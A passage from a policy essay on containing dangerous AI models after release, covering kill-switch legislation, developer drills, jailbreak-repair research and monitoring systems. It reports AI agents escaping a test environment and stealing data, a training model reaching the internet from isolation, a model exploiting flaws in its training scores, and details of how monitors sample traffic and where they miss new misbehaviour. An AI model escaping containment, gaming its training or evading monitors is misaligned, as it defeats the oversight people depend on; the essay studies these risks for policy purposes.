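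These limits would make escape less likely and leave less to clean up if it happened. They would also make AI systems somewhat less useful to the people who buy them. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may not hold in the long run, because they expect economic and strategic pressure to give capable systems ever more access. They recommend preparing for this with testing, monitoring and emergency response plans that are easy to activate, but they leave the contents of the plans to others.

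They also argue that once systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, it will probably happen eventually, because even a well-aligned system can malfunction. Their conclusion depends on a probability they do not estimate. If every deployment carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, 1,000 deployments would bring the total risk to about 63 per cent. At one in a million, the total would be about 0.1 per cent. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for failures, but a government cannot judge from it how urgently to do so.

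### How much computing power does a surviving copy need?

Supporters of containment can reply that a surviving copy is much less dangerous than a model with millions of users. One copy may need only a few chips, but if it needs eight, 1,000 copies need 8,000, which is close to the 10,000 that Barnett gives as the lower figure for training a frontier model. A criminal group that wanted to run a stolen model at that scale would probably have to rent or hijack machines in one of the large data centres that, Barnett reports, hold most of the world's AI computing power. The data centre's owner could then cut the group off.

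This is a good reply for harms that grow with the number of copies running, such as mass fraud or thousands of simultaneous cyberattacks. It works less well when a would-be attacker needs several weeks of advice on making a pathogen, since one copy would be enough. Barnett worries especially about models that could automate AI research, because someone could use a surviving copy to develop better and more efficient models.

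The concentration of computing power may also be temporary. Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly and that smuggled chips may leave no records. More efficient algorithms would let a group do more with each chip. Cloud companies would also have to recognise a prohibited model among their customers' legitimate work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rated data-centre controls as technically ready in 2025, but found that methods for monitoring or restricting consumer computers had no working prototypes.

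## Does containment depend on goodwill?

Someone has to decide to cut off a dangerous model, whether its developer, a cloud company or the owner of the data centre where a stolen copy is running. Some will do so voluntarily, but others will act only if a government can make them, and in 2026 few governments had a law written for that purpose.

### The American order of June 2026

When US officials wanted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 taken offline in June, they had no power designed for stopping an AI model, so they used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology. Perez notes that the Commerce Department has not published its directive and that the legal basis remains unstated.

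Export controls were poorly suited to the task because they keep technology from foreigners, and a jailbreak works equally well for Americans. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, but a company that could would have been able to obey the order and keep selling both models to US citizens at home. The directive also came with no public standard for how dangerous a model must be before the government may act, or for when the model may return, so officials and Anthropic had to negotiate the return case by case.

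Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, did not create such a process. It told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Section 3(c) bars officials from treating that section as authority to require licensing or government approval before release. The order assigns AI security tasks to five departments and offices without naming a leader. Perez's list of the five does not include the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive.

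Companies sometimes comply with requests they could refuse. In June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but did so under protest. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 and that Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, is also voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It recommends four layers of checks in each company: internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. According to the text, turning these steps into law may make sense over time. The accord contains nothing about halting an AI system.

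### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has a more direct power. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93(1)(c) it can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

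The Act gives the Commission much discretion over what evidence it needs, since it may act where "necessary and appropriate". It can evaluate a model itself and accept binding promises from the provider instead of ordering a withdrawal. This flexibility could help in an unforeseen emergency, but it also makes it easier for a provider to argue that the Commission has overreacted.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical care. Article 14 requires them to have a "stop" button or something similar, although EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Someone working for the organisation that uses the system may press the button, but no public authority may. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider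 and the national authority. Perez criticises the Act for setting the order in which the parties tell one another about a problem without requiring any of them to confirm that the system has stopped.

### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and policies from around the world. Seven contain a binding stop provision, which he defines as a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the ability to halt.

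| Instrument | Who can or must act | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | The Commission, national authorities, providers and users | Depends on the type of system or model |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI (2026) | The science minister can order a company to end a violation | After an investigation |
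| Vietnam's Law on AI (2025) | Developers and providers must act, and state agencies can order suspension or recall | After a serious incident |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators can suspend a service | If the provider refuses to correct a fault, or the case is serious |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | The provider must limit or stop its service, and regulators can order it stopped | After a major security threat, or if the provider refuses to correct a fault |
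| California's AI Transparency Act (2024) | A developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | If the customer disables the marking of AI-generated content |

Only the EU Act, Korea's informatization law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system while it runs. The other laws mostly end a service or someone's right to use the system. California's law, for example, leaves the system running for every other customer. Article 93(1)(c) of the EU Act is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to the underlying general-purpose model.

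The figure of seven in forty understates how common binding stop provisions are in law. Twelve of the forty are international texts, technical standards or company policies, most of which have no legal force. Another thirteen are American state statutes on companion chatbots, which all deal with much the same problem. Seven of the remaining fifteen have a binding stop provision.

Perez also left out laws not specific to AI, such as vehicle codes. Governments can use such laws, as the June directive shows, but laws written for other fields may cover the wrong people or require the wrong evidence.

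Britain had no binding AI statute in July 2026, according to Perez, so no proposal for emergency shutdown powers over AI had become law there by then. To order a shutdown, the government would have to use a power written for other purposes. The closest is probably the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. The government did not use those powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

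Using a legal power to stop the model may also leave an AI agent partly running. Perez counts at least six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to other software, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If a developer stops the model from answering, instructions that the agent has already issued may still take effect. If a customer cuts one connection, the agent's program may switch to another. No law in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none requires a halt at several of these places at once.

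### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress has considered giving the US government a power of this kind. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The draft on Lieu's website (US House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) works as follows.

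- **Coverage.** The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year.
- **Capability.** Companies must be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They must report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.
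- **Covered incidents.** These include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal nobody intended. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- **Orders.** If the department finds that such an incident has occurred, it may order a proportionate response after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company must preserve the weights and usage data, tell its users and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check.
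- **Appeals.** A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department has five days to answer. The order stays in force meanwhile, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.
- **Penalties.** Fines can reach $2 million a day for breaking the Act and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The larger daily fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it is about 15 per cent of daily revenue, and the company might pay it while fighting the order. The Justice Department could still ask a court to intervene. An EU fine of 3 per cent on the same $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, or 75 days of the American fine.

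FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that the bill would make developers legally responsible for harm their software causes. The draft bill contains no such rule. It would fine companies that fail to meet the duties it creates.

### Gaps in the bill

The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", and a company could reply that the agents were still carrying out their assigned test. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days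 before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why the exclusion fits the case badly.

The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have qualified either. Nobody showed that it had caused deaths or large losses. Most of the bill's definitions concern a model acting against its developer's wishes, but the danger here came from what people might ask the model to do. The department can issue an order only after it determines that an incident "has occurred", so a government worried about the same jailbreak would probably have to use export controls again.

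The revenue test could also exclude the newest models. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the government acted, so it had earned nothing in the previous year. If the $500 million test applies to all of the company's advanced AI, Anthropic might be covered, but if it applies to each model separately, a new one would be exempt for months. The department could settle the question in its rules.

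Ted Lieu has acknowledged another gap. He said in a news report, which his office reproduces, that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

### The other bills

Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected that the requirement was so broad that it could affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause further delay. The House bill's thresholds would address much of Paul's objection, since they would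 cover few companies.

Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency write standards for controlling AI agents. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

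The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. Otherwise it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may then improve, because Democrats will control both chambers and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a business leaders' group has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. President Trump could still veto any bill, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of new laws uncertain under divided government.

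### Why a developer might hesitate

Without a legal order, the company decides whether to withdraw a faulty model, and it bears only part of the harm. Suppose the model does $100 million of damage a day to people outside the company, and lawsuits and lost reputation will eventually cost the company 5 per cent of this. Withdrawing the model would cost the company $10 million a day and its customers another $5 million. Withdrawal would save society $85 million a day, but the company would lose $10 million to avoid losing $5 million. Strict liability for the damage would make withdrawal the cheaper choice for the company, and executives who cared about the victims might withdraw the model even without such liability.

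Customers' reliance on a model also gives its developer a reason to delay shutting it down. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work built around a model could stop overnight if the model disappeared, and that using a kill switch too aggressively could itself do economic harm. Darren Guccione, who runs another security company, expects smaller businesses to suffer most because they are more likely to depend on a single model. They advise customers to list the tasks that depend on each model and arrange substitutes, which is sensible even though both men sell security products. If customers did this, developers would have less reason to delay.

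Many customers seem unprepared to stop AI systems themselves. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, according to ITPro, and 79 per cent said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent Kiteworks had forecast.

User protests can quickly reverse the withdrawal of a model, as happened with GPT-4o in August 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o from the models that ChatGPT users could choose. Many users protested, some because they preferred GPT-4o's warmer style and others because they had grown attached to it. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

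OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for reasons other than danger, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a dangerous model. It would have had a stronger case for resisting the protests if it could have pointed to a serious risk. But users objected even though OpenAI offered them a newer and generally more capable model, so a developer planning a withdrawal cannot assume that a good substitute will satisfy everyone.

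### The voluntary pauses of 2026

Developers held back several times in 2026 when no law required it. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had rolled back part of Mythos Preview's training in February, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how the training scored its work. In April it had frozen some of its reinforcement learning environments. According to Perez, it disclosed neither delay at the time. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued.

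The autumn's limits on GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were voluntary too, as was Anthropic's November pause, the broadest of these steps.

These decisions are evidence of goodwill. Some must have cost money, and a company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to report doubts about its product. Anthropic's silence about its delays also suggests that developers may pause more often than the public knows.

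They are weaker evidence about containment, because all of them concerned training, internal work or models that the general public did not yet have. Customers are disappointed when a developer holds back a new model, but withdrawing an old one breaks things they have already built. The Fable 5 case came closer to testing whether a developer would willingly withdraw a model. Anthropic let the government's 90-minute deadline pass and acted only after receiving a formal directive. Anthropic believed the danger was minor, so its refusal does not show that it would have kept selling a model it considered dangerous, but it does show that goodwill is not enough when a developer and a government disagree about the facts.

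The companies' written policies do not fill this gap. Perez found that the frontier safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contain promises to delay or halt development or release, but none to stop a model that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 *Responsible AI Standard* comes closer by requiring developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version and how long the change would take to reach every user.

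In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies called for an international ability to slow the development of automated AI research. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated checkpoints in an essay that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the same day. Perez points out that these proposals concern the pace of development and do not address how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

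### The cost of a mistaken order

A government that can force a withdrawal can also force a mistaken one. No published estimate gives the cost of withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the test for emergency shutdowns, which weighs the expected harm prevented against the cost of acting, also applies to each day that a model stays offline. If *P* is again the chance that the danger is real, *h* the harm per day if it is, and *c* the daily cost of the stop, a stop that would prevent all of the harm is worth continuing as long as

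*P* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose *c* is $10 million a day and *h* is $200 million a day. Officials should stop the model if they think the chance of a real danger is above 5 per cent. If they put it at 30 per cent, they are right to act, even though the danger will probably turn out not to be real. Now suppose three days of testing reduce the chance to 2 per cent. Keeping the model offline then prevents $4 million of expected harm a day but costs $10 million. If approval takes 18 days, as it did in June, the extra 15 days cost $90 million more than the harm they are expected to prevent.

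Under these assumptions, the slow correction causes far more damage than the initial mistake. A government with a fast and credible way of restoring models could justify acting on weaker evidence. The appeal procedure in the AI Kill Switch Act would help, because a company could get an answer within a week. But the bill contains no test for when a model may return, and the department would be reviewing its own decision.

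Mistaken orders also do harm that the formula leaves out. The government acted against Fable 5 after Amazon reported a weakness in it. If developers expect such action after every report, they have a reason to give outside researchers less access, which would make detection worse.

### Who should hold the switch?

Kennedy wants the companies to control the kill switch. FOX 13 Seattle quotes him as saying that neither the federal government "or any government" should be in charge of it. Ted Lieu argues in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from his office, that the federal government needs clear authority and a process for shutting down rogue models. Both proposals would require a company to have a switch operated by its own staff. They differ on what happens when the company does not want to use it.

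A company knows its own system best and can act without waiting for several departments to consult. Leaving the shutdown decision to the company also prevents officials from shutting down a model for political reasons. That worry is not just theoretical, since several outside experts thought the government had overreacted in the dispute over Fable 5. But Kennedy's approach would legally require companies to be able to shut a model down without ever requiring them to do it. In 340 of the incidents that Perez studied, someone could have stopped the harmful system but did not.

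Government authority deals with that problem if officials have good evidence. If competitors sold equally dangerous models, a government could also order them all to act together, so that none would lose customers to the others by complying. But an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to the company whose system caused the incident.

Perez would give public authorities emergency power over developers, cloud computing and other infrastructure, and give supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need. This would make a government less dependent on the company's own account of the danger. That dependence was a serious weakness in June.

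Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has endorsed human-controlled switches for AI agents in emergencies. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called a switch "not enough" and argued for continuous automated monitoring. These positions are compatible, since a switch helps only once someone has noticed the danger.

### Which steps rest on law?

The balance between consent and law varies with the step and the place.

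| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Federal testing is voluntary, but California requires developers to report critical safety incidents | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents |
| Decision | The developer decides unless officials can borrow a power such as export control | The developer decides first, but the Commission can require a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
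| Execution | The developer carries it out, and penalties depend on the power that officials used | The developer carries it out, or faces a fine |
| Removal of copies | No AI-specific power covers copies outside the developer's control | The Commission can require a recall, but a developer cannot retrieve files from private machines |
| Recovery | The developer and officials negotiate | The Act does not define when a withdrawn model is safe to return |

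New York will require similar incident reports from 1 January 2027. Neither its law nor California's lets officials interrupt the model after they receive a report. Perez found no instrument anywhere that applies to the websites where people download models, so whether open-weight copies are removed depends on the websites' own policies.

In the US, containment depends mainly on developers' consent, though officials could also use export controls if they were willing to stretch them. EU law provides a basis for deciding to withdraw a general-purpose model, but the developer still has to carry out the withdrawal, and any fine comes after the harm. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, the US government would have clearer power to order a stop after certain severe incidents. It would still depend heavily on companies to report those incidents, and companies can't report incidents they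 haven't noticed.

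## Does practice make containment more reliable?

A legal order to withdraw a model takes effect faster if the company already knows how to carry it out. Supporters of containment therefore put much of their trust in practice. A developer has practised withdrawal if it has:

- a named person, with a deputy, who may restrict or withdraw a model at any hour
- a written procedure that staff have carried out, at least in rehearsal
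- triggers agreed in advance, so that nobody has to argue about the threshold during an emergency
- a substitute model that customers have already tried
- recorded times for each step, up to the moment when the last customer loses access.

Developers get regular practice at switching models off because they retire old ones. But they announce retirements in advance and give customers time to move, so they do not get practice at making the hurried decision that an emergency requires.

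Outsiders cannot tell who would make that decision. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and three colleagues reconstructed a typical frontier developer's controls from laws and companies' published safety policies. These documents identify someone who may temporarily widen a model's use before an audit, but nobody who may narrow it. They also don't identify anyone with the power to pause or restrict a system. Companies may have given someone that power without disclosing it.

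### Repairing a safeguard from a few examples

Sometimes a developer can repair the safeguard and leave the model online, as Anthropic did when it trained a new classifier for Fable 5. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such repairs work when a developer learns quickly from each successful attack. It noted that attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest defences within hours of release.

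The researchers used six known jailbreaking strategies, such as putting a request into code or leading a conversation towards a forbidden topic in small steps. For each strategy, the defender saw a few successful attacks, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of them aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used the imitations in five kinds of repair, from simple text filters to retraining the classifier that screens users' requests. They tested the repairs on three language models, with new attacks of the same kind and with altered versions that the defender had not seen.

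Retraining the classifier worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of the same attacks more than 240-fold and that of the altered versions more than 15-fold. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent with the full set of imitations.

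These reductions are large, but an attacker can try more than once. Suppose an altered attack worked half the time before the repair and works one time in 30 afterwards. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 16 per cent. A repair therefore protects much better when the developer also notices repeated attempts and can stop the same person from opening new accounts.

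The damage model gives reason for similar caution. If harm falls in proportion to the success rate, cutting that rate 15-fold leaves *q*, the surviving share of the harm rate, at about 7 per cent. Harm that doubles every day would then return to its old rate in about four days, so the developer would have to keep making repairs.

Peng and colleagues say that success in the real world depends on the developer finding a new jailbreak before criminals do much with it, and having set procedures to test and release a repair quickly. They consider the approach inadequate by itself where a single answer could cause great harm. They also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, and did not test the repair system against attackers who knew how it worked.

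### Attackers who adapt

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two fixed defences, including a widely used classifier from Meta, against two automated attacks that revise their prompts after each failure. The attacks defeated both defences. Much of the case for continual repair rests on results like this, because a defence that isn't updated in response to the attacks it blocks gives the attacker unlimited chances to find its weak points.

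Continual retraining helps, but how much depends on the attack. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a classifier that kept learning from new jailbreaks reached its best protection after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38). It learned more slowly against more complex attacks, and its protection often levelled off below its level against simpler ones. More retraining of the same kind might not close that gap.

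The classifier in *DARWIN* (2026) trains against an automated attacker that also improves. It caught 95.0 per cent of unsafe content on average across nine test sets, more than any other classifier compared, but still missed one item in 20. The test sets also could not adapt to the classifier as a human attacker can.

Repairs can also block ordinary users' harmless requests. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) aims for a detector that adapts with little human help and raises exceptionally few false alarms. The second requirement is demanding for a popular service. If a model receives ten million harmless requests a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent blocks 10,000 of them, and a developer in a hurry may accept a much higher rate.

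These experiments are good evidence that developers can repair classifiers quickly once they have an example of the attack. But they leave out the human work of recognising the first attack among millions of requests, persuading a manager to act and checking that the repair has not broken customers' products.

### What developers set up in 2026

Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours. It also opened a programme for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It promised to start putting preliminary protections in place against the most severe class of jailbreaks immediately after confirming their severity.

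Anthropic set no time limit for confirming a jailbreak's severity. Its example of the worst class is a jailbreak already in use for devastating attacks on power grids or banks, so even immediate action would come after much of the harm. The team could also help only after someone had reported a weakness.

OpenAI had a different problem. It received warnings about its agents' behaviour in the summer but, Axios reported, failed to act on several of them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes its new procedures, which mainly cover training, testing and internal use. Monitoring software reads the models' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity.

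This rule reverses the burden of proof. Uncertainty is now itself a reason to stop.

The rule might have helped on 19 July. The agents read OpenAI's stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after that day's alert, so a pause after 30 minutes would have come in time to prevent this. But staff linked the alert to the hacking tests only later, so they might not have known what to pause. The rule also depends on tools to find and halt tests across the whole company, which OpenAI was still developing.

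The table separates what the two companies promised from what they have reported.

| Measure | Promise | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's watch on jailbreak reports | Staff on duty at all hours | No response times in the announcement |
| OpenAI's alerts | Tell staff within 30 minutes | 15 minutes in a real case in September |
| OpenAI's pause rule | Pause after 30 minutes of doubt | A person began to review the September case three minutes after the alert |
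| OpenAI's automatic stop | End a test if staff do not answer an alert | Under development in August |
| OpenAI's rules on who decides | Name who may pause, isolate and restore systems | Under development in August |

The September case is the best evidence so far that preparation helped. A model in training had found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In July, the company had taken more than eight days to notice the theft from Hugging Face.

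The comparison does not isolate the effect of practice. OpenAI had no monitors for this kind of misbehaviour running on the July tests, so adding them later could account for the whole improvement. The reported times also run only until the review began, so they do not measure how quickly anyone stopped the model.

OpenAI also replayed the July incident to test its claim that the new monitors would have caught it in time. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, but nobody has published an independent check.

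The monitors may be weaker against new kinds of misbehaviour. The cheapest layer looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity and passes what it flags to more thorough reviewers. OpenAI is still evaluating whether this layer can detect unfamiliar problems, so it also sends the reviewers a random 5 per cent of the traffic the layer has not flagged. These random checks work much better against long campaigns than brief ones. If the layer missed a new problem completely, a single bad exchange would have a 5 per cent chance of review, while an agent that misbehaved in 50 exchanges would have a 92 per cent chance of having at least one reviewed, assuming independent sampling.

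### Government exercises

In June 2024 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, held the first federal exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. It was a tabletop exercise, in which participants discuss what they would do in a simulated incident. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia talking through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system.

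CISA held another exercise later that year. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the aims of both as finding opportunities to share information, working out how government and companies should deal with each other, and identifying areas for joint action. CISA used the lessons in a playbook on sharing information about AI incidents, published in January 2025.

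These exercises probably helped people learn whom to call. They provide little evidence about containment, because their stated aims did not include withdrawing a harmful model, and a tabletop discussion cannot show how long it takes to switch one off. The dispute over Fable 5 two years later was about how severe a weakness was and who should decide. An exercise with officials and developers could have rehearsed that dispute, but only if participants disagreed about the danger, since responding is easier when everyone accepts the organisers' account of it.

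### Emergency planning in China

China has gone further in writing AI into its general emergency system. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases:

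1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction.

A national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies automatically monitor a model's inputs and outputs and review their response after an incident. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government lacked, among other things, a severity scale agreed in advance.

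Zhang and colleagues want to add thresholds to the first two phases. Developers would announce which dangerous abilities they will test for, what result would trigger stronger protection and what that protection would be. They would repeat the tests at set intervals. The proposal uses the language of emergency response mainly to strengthen prevention, and the researchers compare it to fire-resistant building codes more than to fire escapes. They also note that China's existing AI rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security, so the guidelines are weak evidence of readiness for a catastrophe.

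Deadlines for reporting incidents are another kind of agreed trigger. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI took a month to report the Medicare breach, and might have reported it sooner if such a deadline had applied.

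### Do drills work in other fields?

Cybersecurity incidents most obviously resemble AI incidents, but the evidence that practice helps with them is correlational. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2022* covered 550 organisations that had suffered a breach. The average breach cost about $2.66 million less at organisations that had a response team and regularly tested its plan than at those that did neither. Organisations that test their plans may also have more money, better security and more competent managers, any of which could explain the difference. IBM also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells incident response services.

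Medicine offers better evidence, because researchers can assign hospitals to training at random. Its emergencies also require a team to act within minutes, as when a baby's shoulder gets stuck after the head is born (shoulder dystocia). *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (Draycott and colleagues, 2008) compared births at a hospital in Bristol before and after it introduced compulsory practical training. The share of these emergencies that injured the baby fell from 9.3 to 2.3 per cent. The study had no comparison hospital, so other improvements in care may have contributed.

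*Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome* (Fransen and colleagues, 2017) reports a Dutch trial that randomly assigned 24 maternity units to a day of simulated emergencies or to no such training. The overall rate of serious complications was about the same in both groups. Injuries from shoulder dystocia were roughly half as common in the trained units, although the estimate was imprecise. Training seems to have helped most with an emergency that staff can recognise and treat with a known set of manoeuvres.

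Another hospital trial tested something close to the arrangements that AI developers are now building. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman et al., 2005) reports a trial in 23 Australian hospitals, some of which were chosen at random to set up emergency teams that staff were to call whenever a patient's condition crossed a fixed threshold. Calls rose sharply, but the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths was not clearly lower than in the other hospitals. Staff often failed to call the team for patients who met the criteria. The trial suggests that having OpenAI's paging system or Anthropic's new team in place does not show that they work, since their value depends on what people do when an alert comes.

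Power grids provide little evidence on this question. North American reliability standards require transmission operators to train their staff every year in restoring power after a blackout, so researchers can't compare trained operators with untrained ones.

A drill that exposes a weakness shortens the next response only if someone then pays to fix it, and in public health the difficulty has been acting on what drills find. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not prepared for the extreme demands of one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in 2024, found that the authorities had not done enough to act on the lessons of such exercises.

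### What carries over to AI

The medical trials suggest that practice works best on steps that repeat from one incident to the next. For an AI developer, these are reaching the person in charge, cutting off access, informing the cloud companies and moving customers to a substitute. The fault itself will usually be new, so drills should speed up these steps, and perhaps the decision to take them, but help much less with noticing the harm.

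This limits the gain, because noticing often takes the most time. If practice had halved the time for deciding and executing in the Fable 5 case but left the time for noticing unchanged, the withdrawal would have taken about 2.9 days instead of 3.5. That would have reduced the damage by about 17 per cent if the harm had been steady, and by about 37 per cent if it had doubled every day. These reductions are worthwhile, but the cut in *T* is far smaller than the tenfold cut that makes containment look so powerful in the damage model.

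Attackers can also study a developer's procedures and adapt to avoid them, as the experiments with adaptive jailbreaks show, whereas hospital patients don't change their symptoms to evade the staff's procedures. And everyone in a maternity ward wants the emergency to end, but a company may not want to withdraw its product. According to *Beyond Training*, 15 of 20 methods for monitoring and controlling models in use already run on commercial technology, but they are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates. A developer's drills therefore don't show whether anyone could contain a model held by a thief, or by a rival company that refuses to switch it off.

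Developers could produce better evidence than they have so far. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off some of the company's own servers at random, so that engineers have to design services that survive the loss. An AI developer could similarly stage unannounced alerts at random hours, using a fault that the responders have never seen, and publish how long each step of the response took. It could also move a small, randomly chosen group of consenting customers to a substitute model for an hour. If their products kept working, the developer would have evidence that it could withdraw the main model without breaking them. If the products failed, customers would learn which tasks had no fallback before an emergency forced the developer to withdraw the model for everyone.

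## Can controls before release carry the load alone?

Even a well-practised withdrawal has gaps, so sceptics want developers to stop dangerous models before release. The 2026 releases offer some evidence about whether controls before release work better than containment afterwards.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Most of these controls start from capability thresholds, which developers set in different places.

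| Danger | Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Anthropic | Tier 1: meaningful help with known methods of attack, though large operations still need people | Tier 2: whole operations without people, using new methods |
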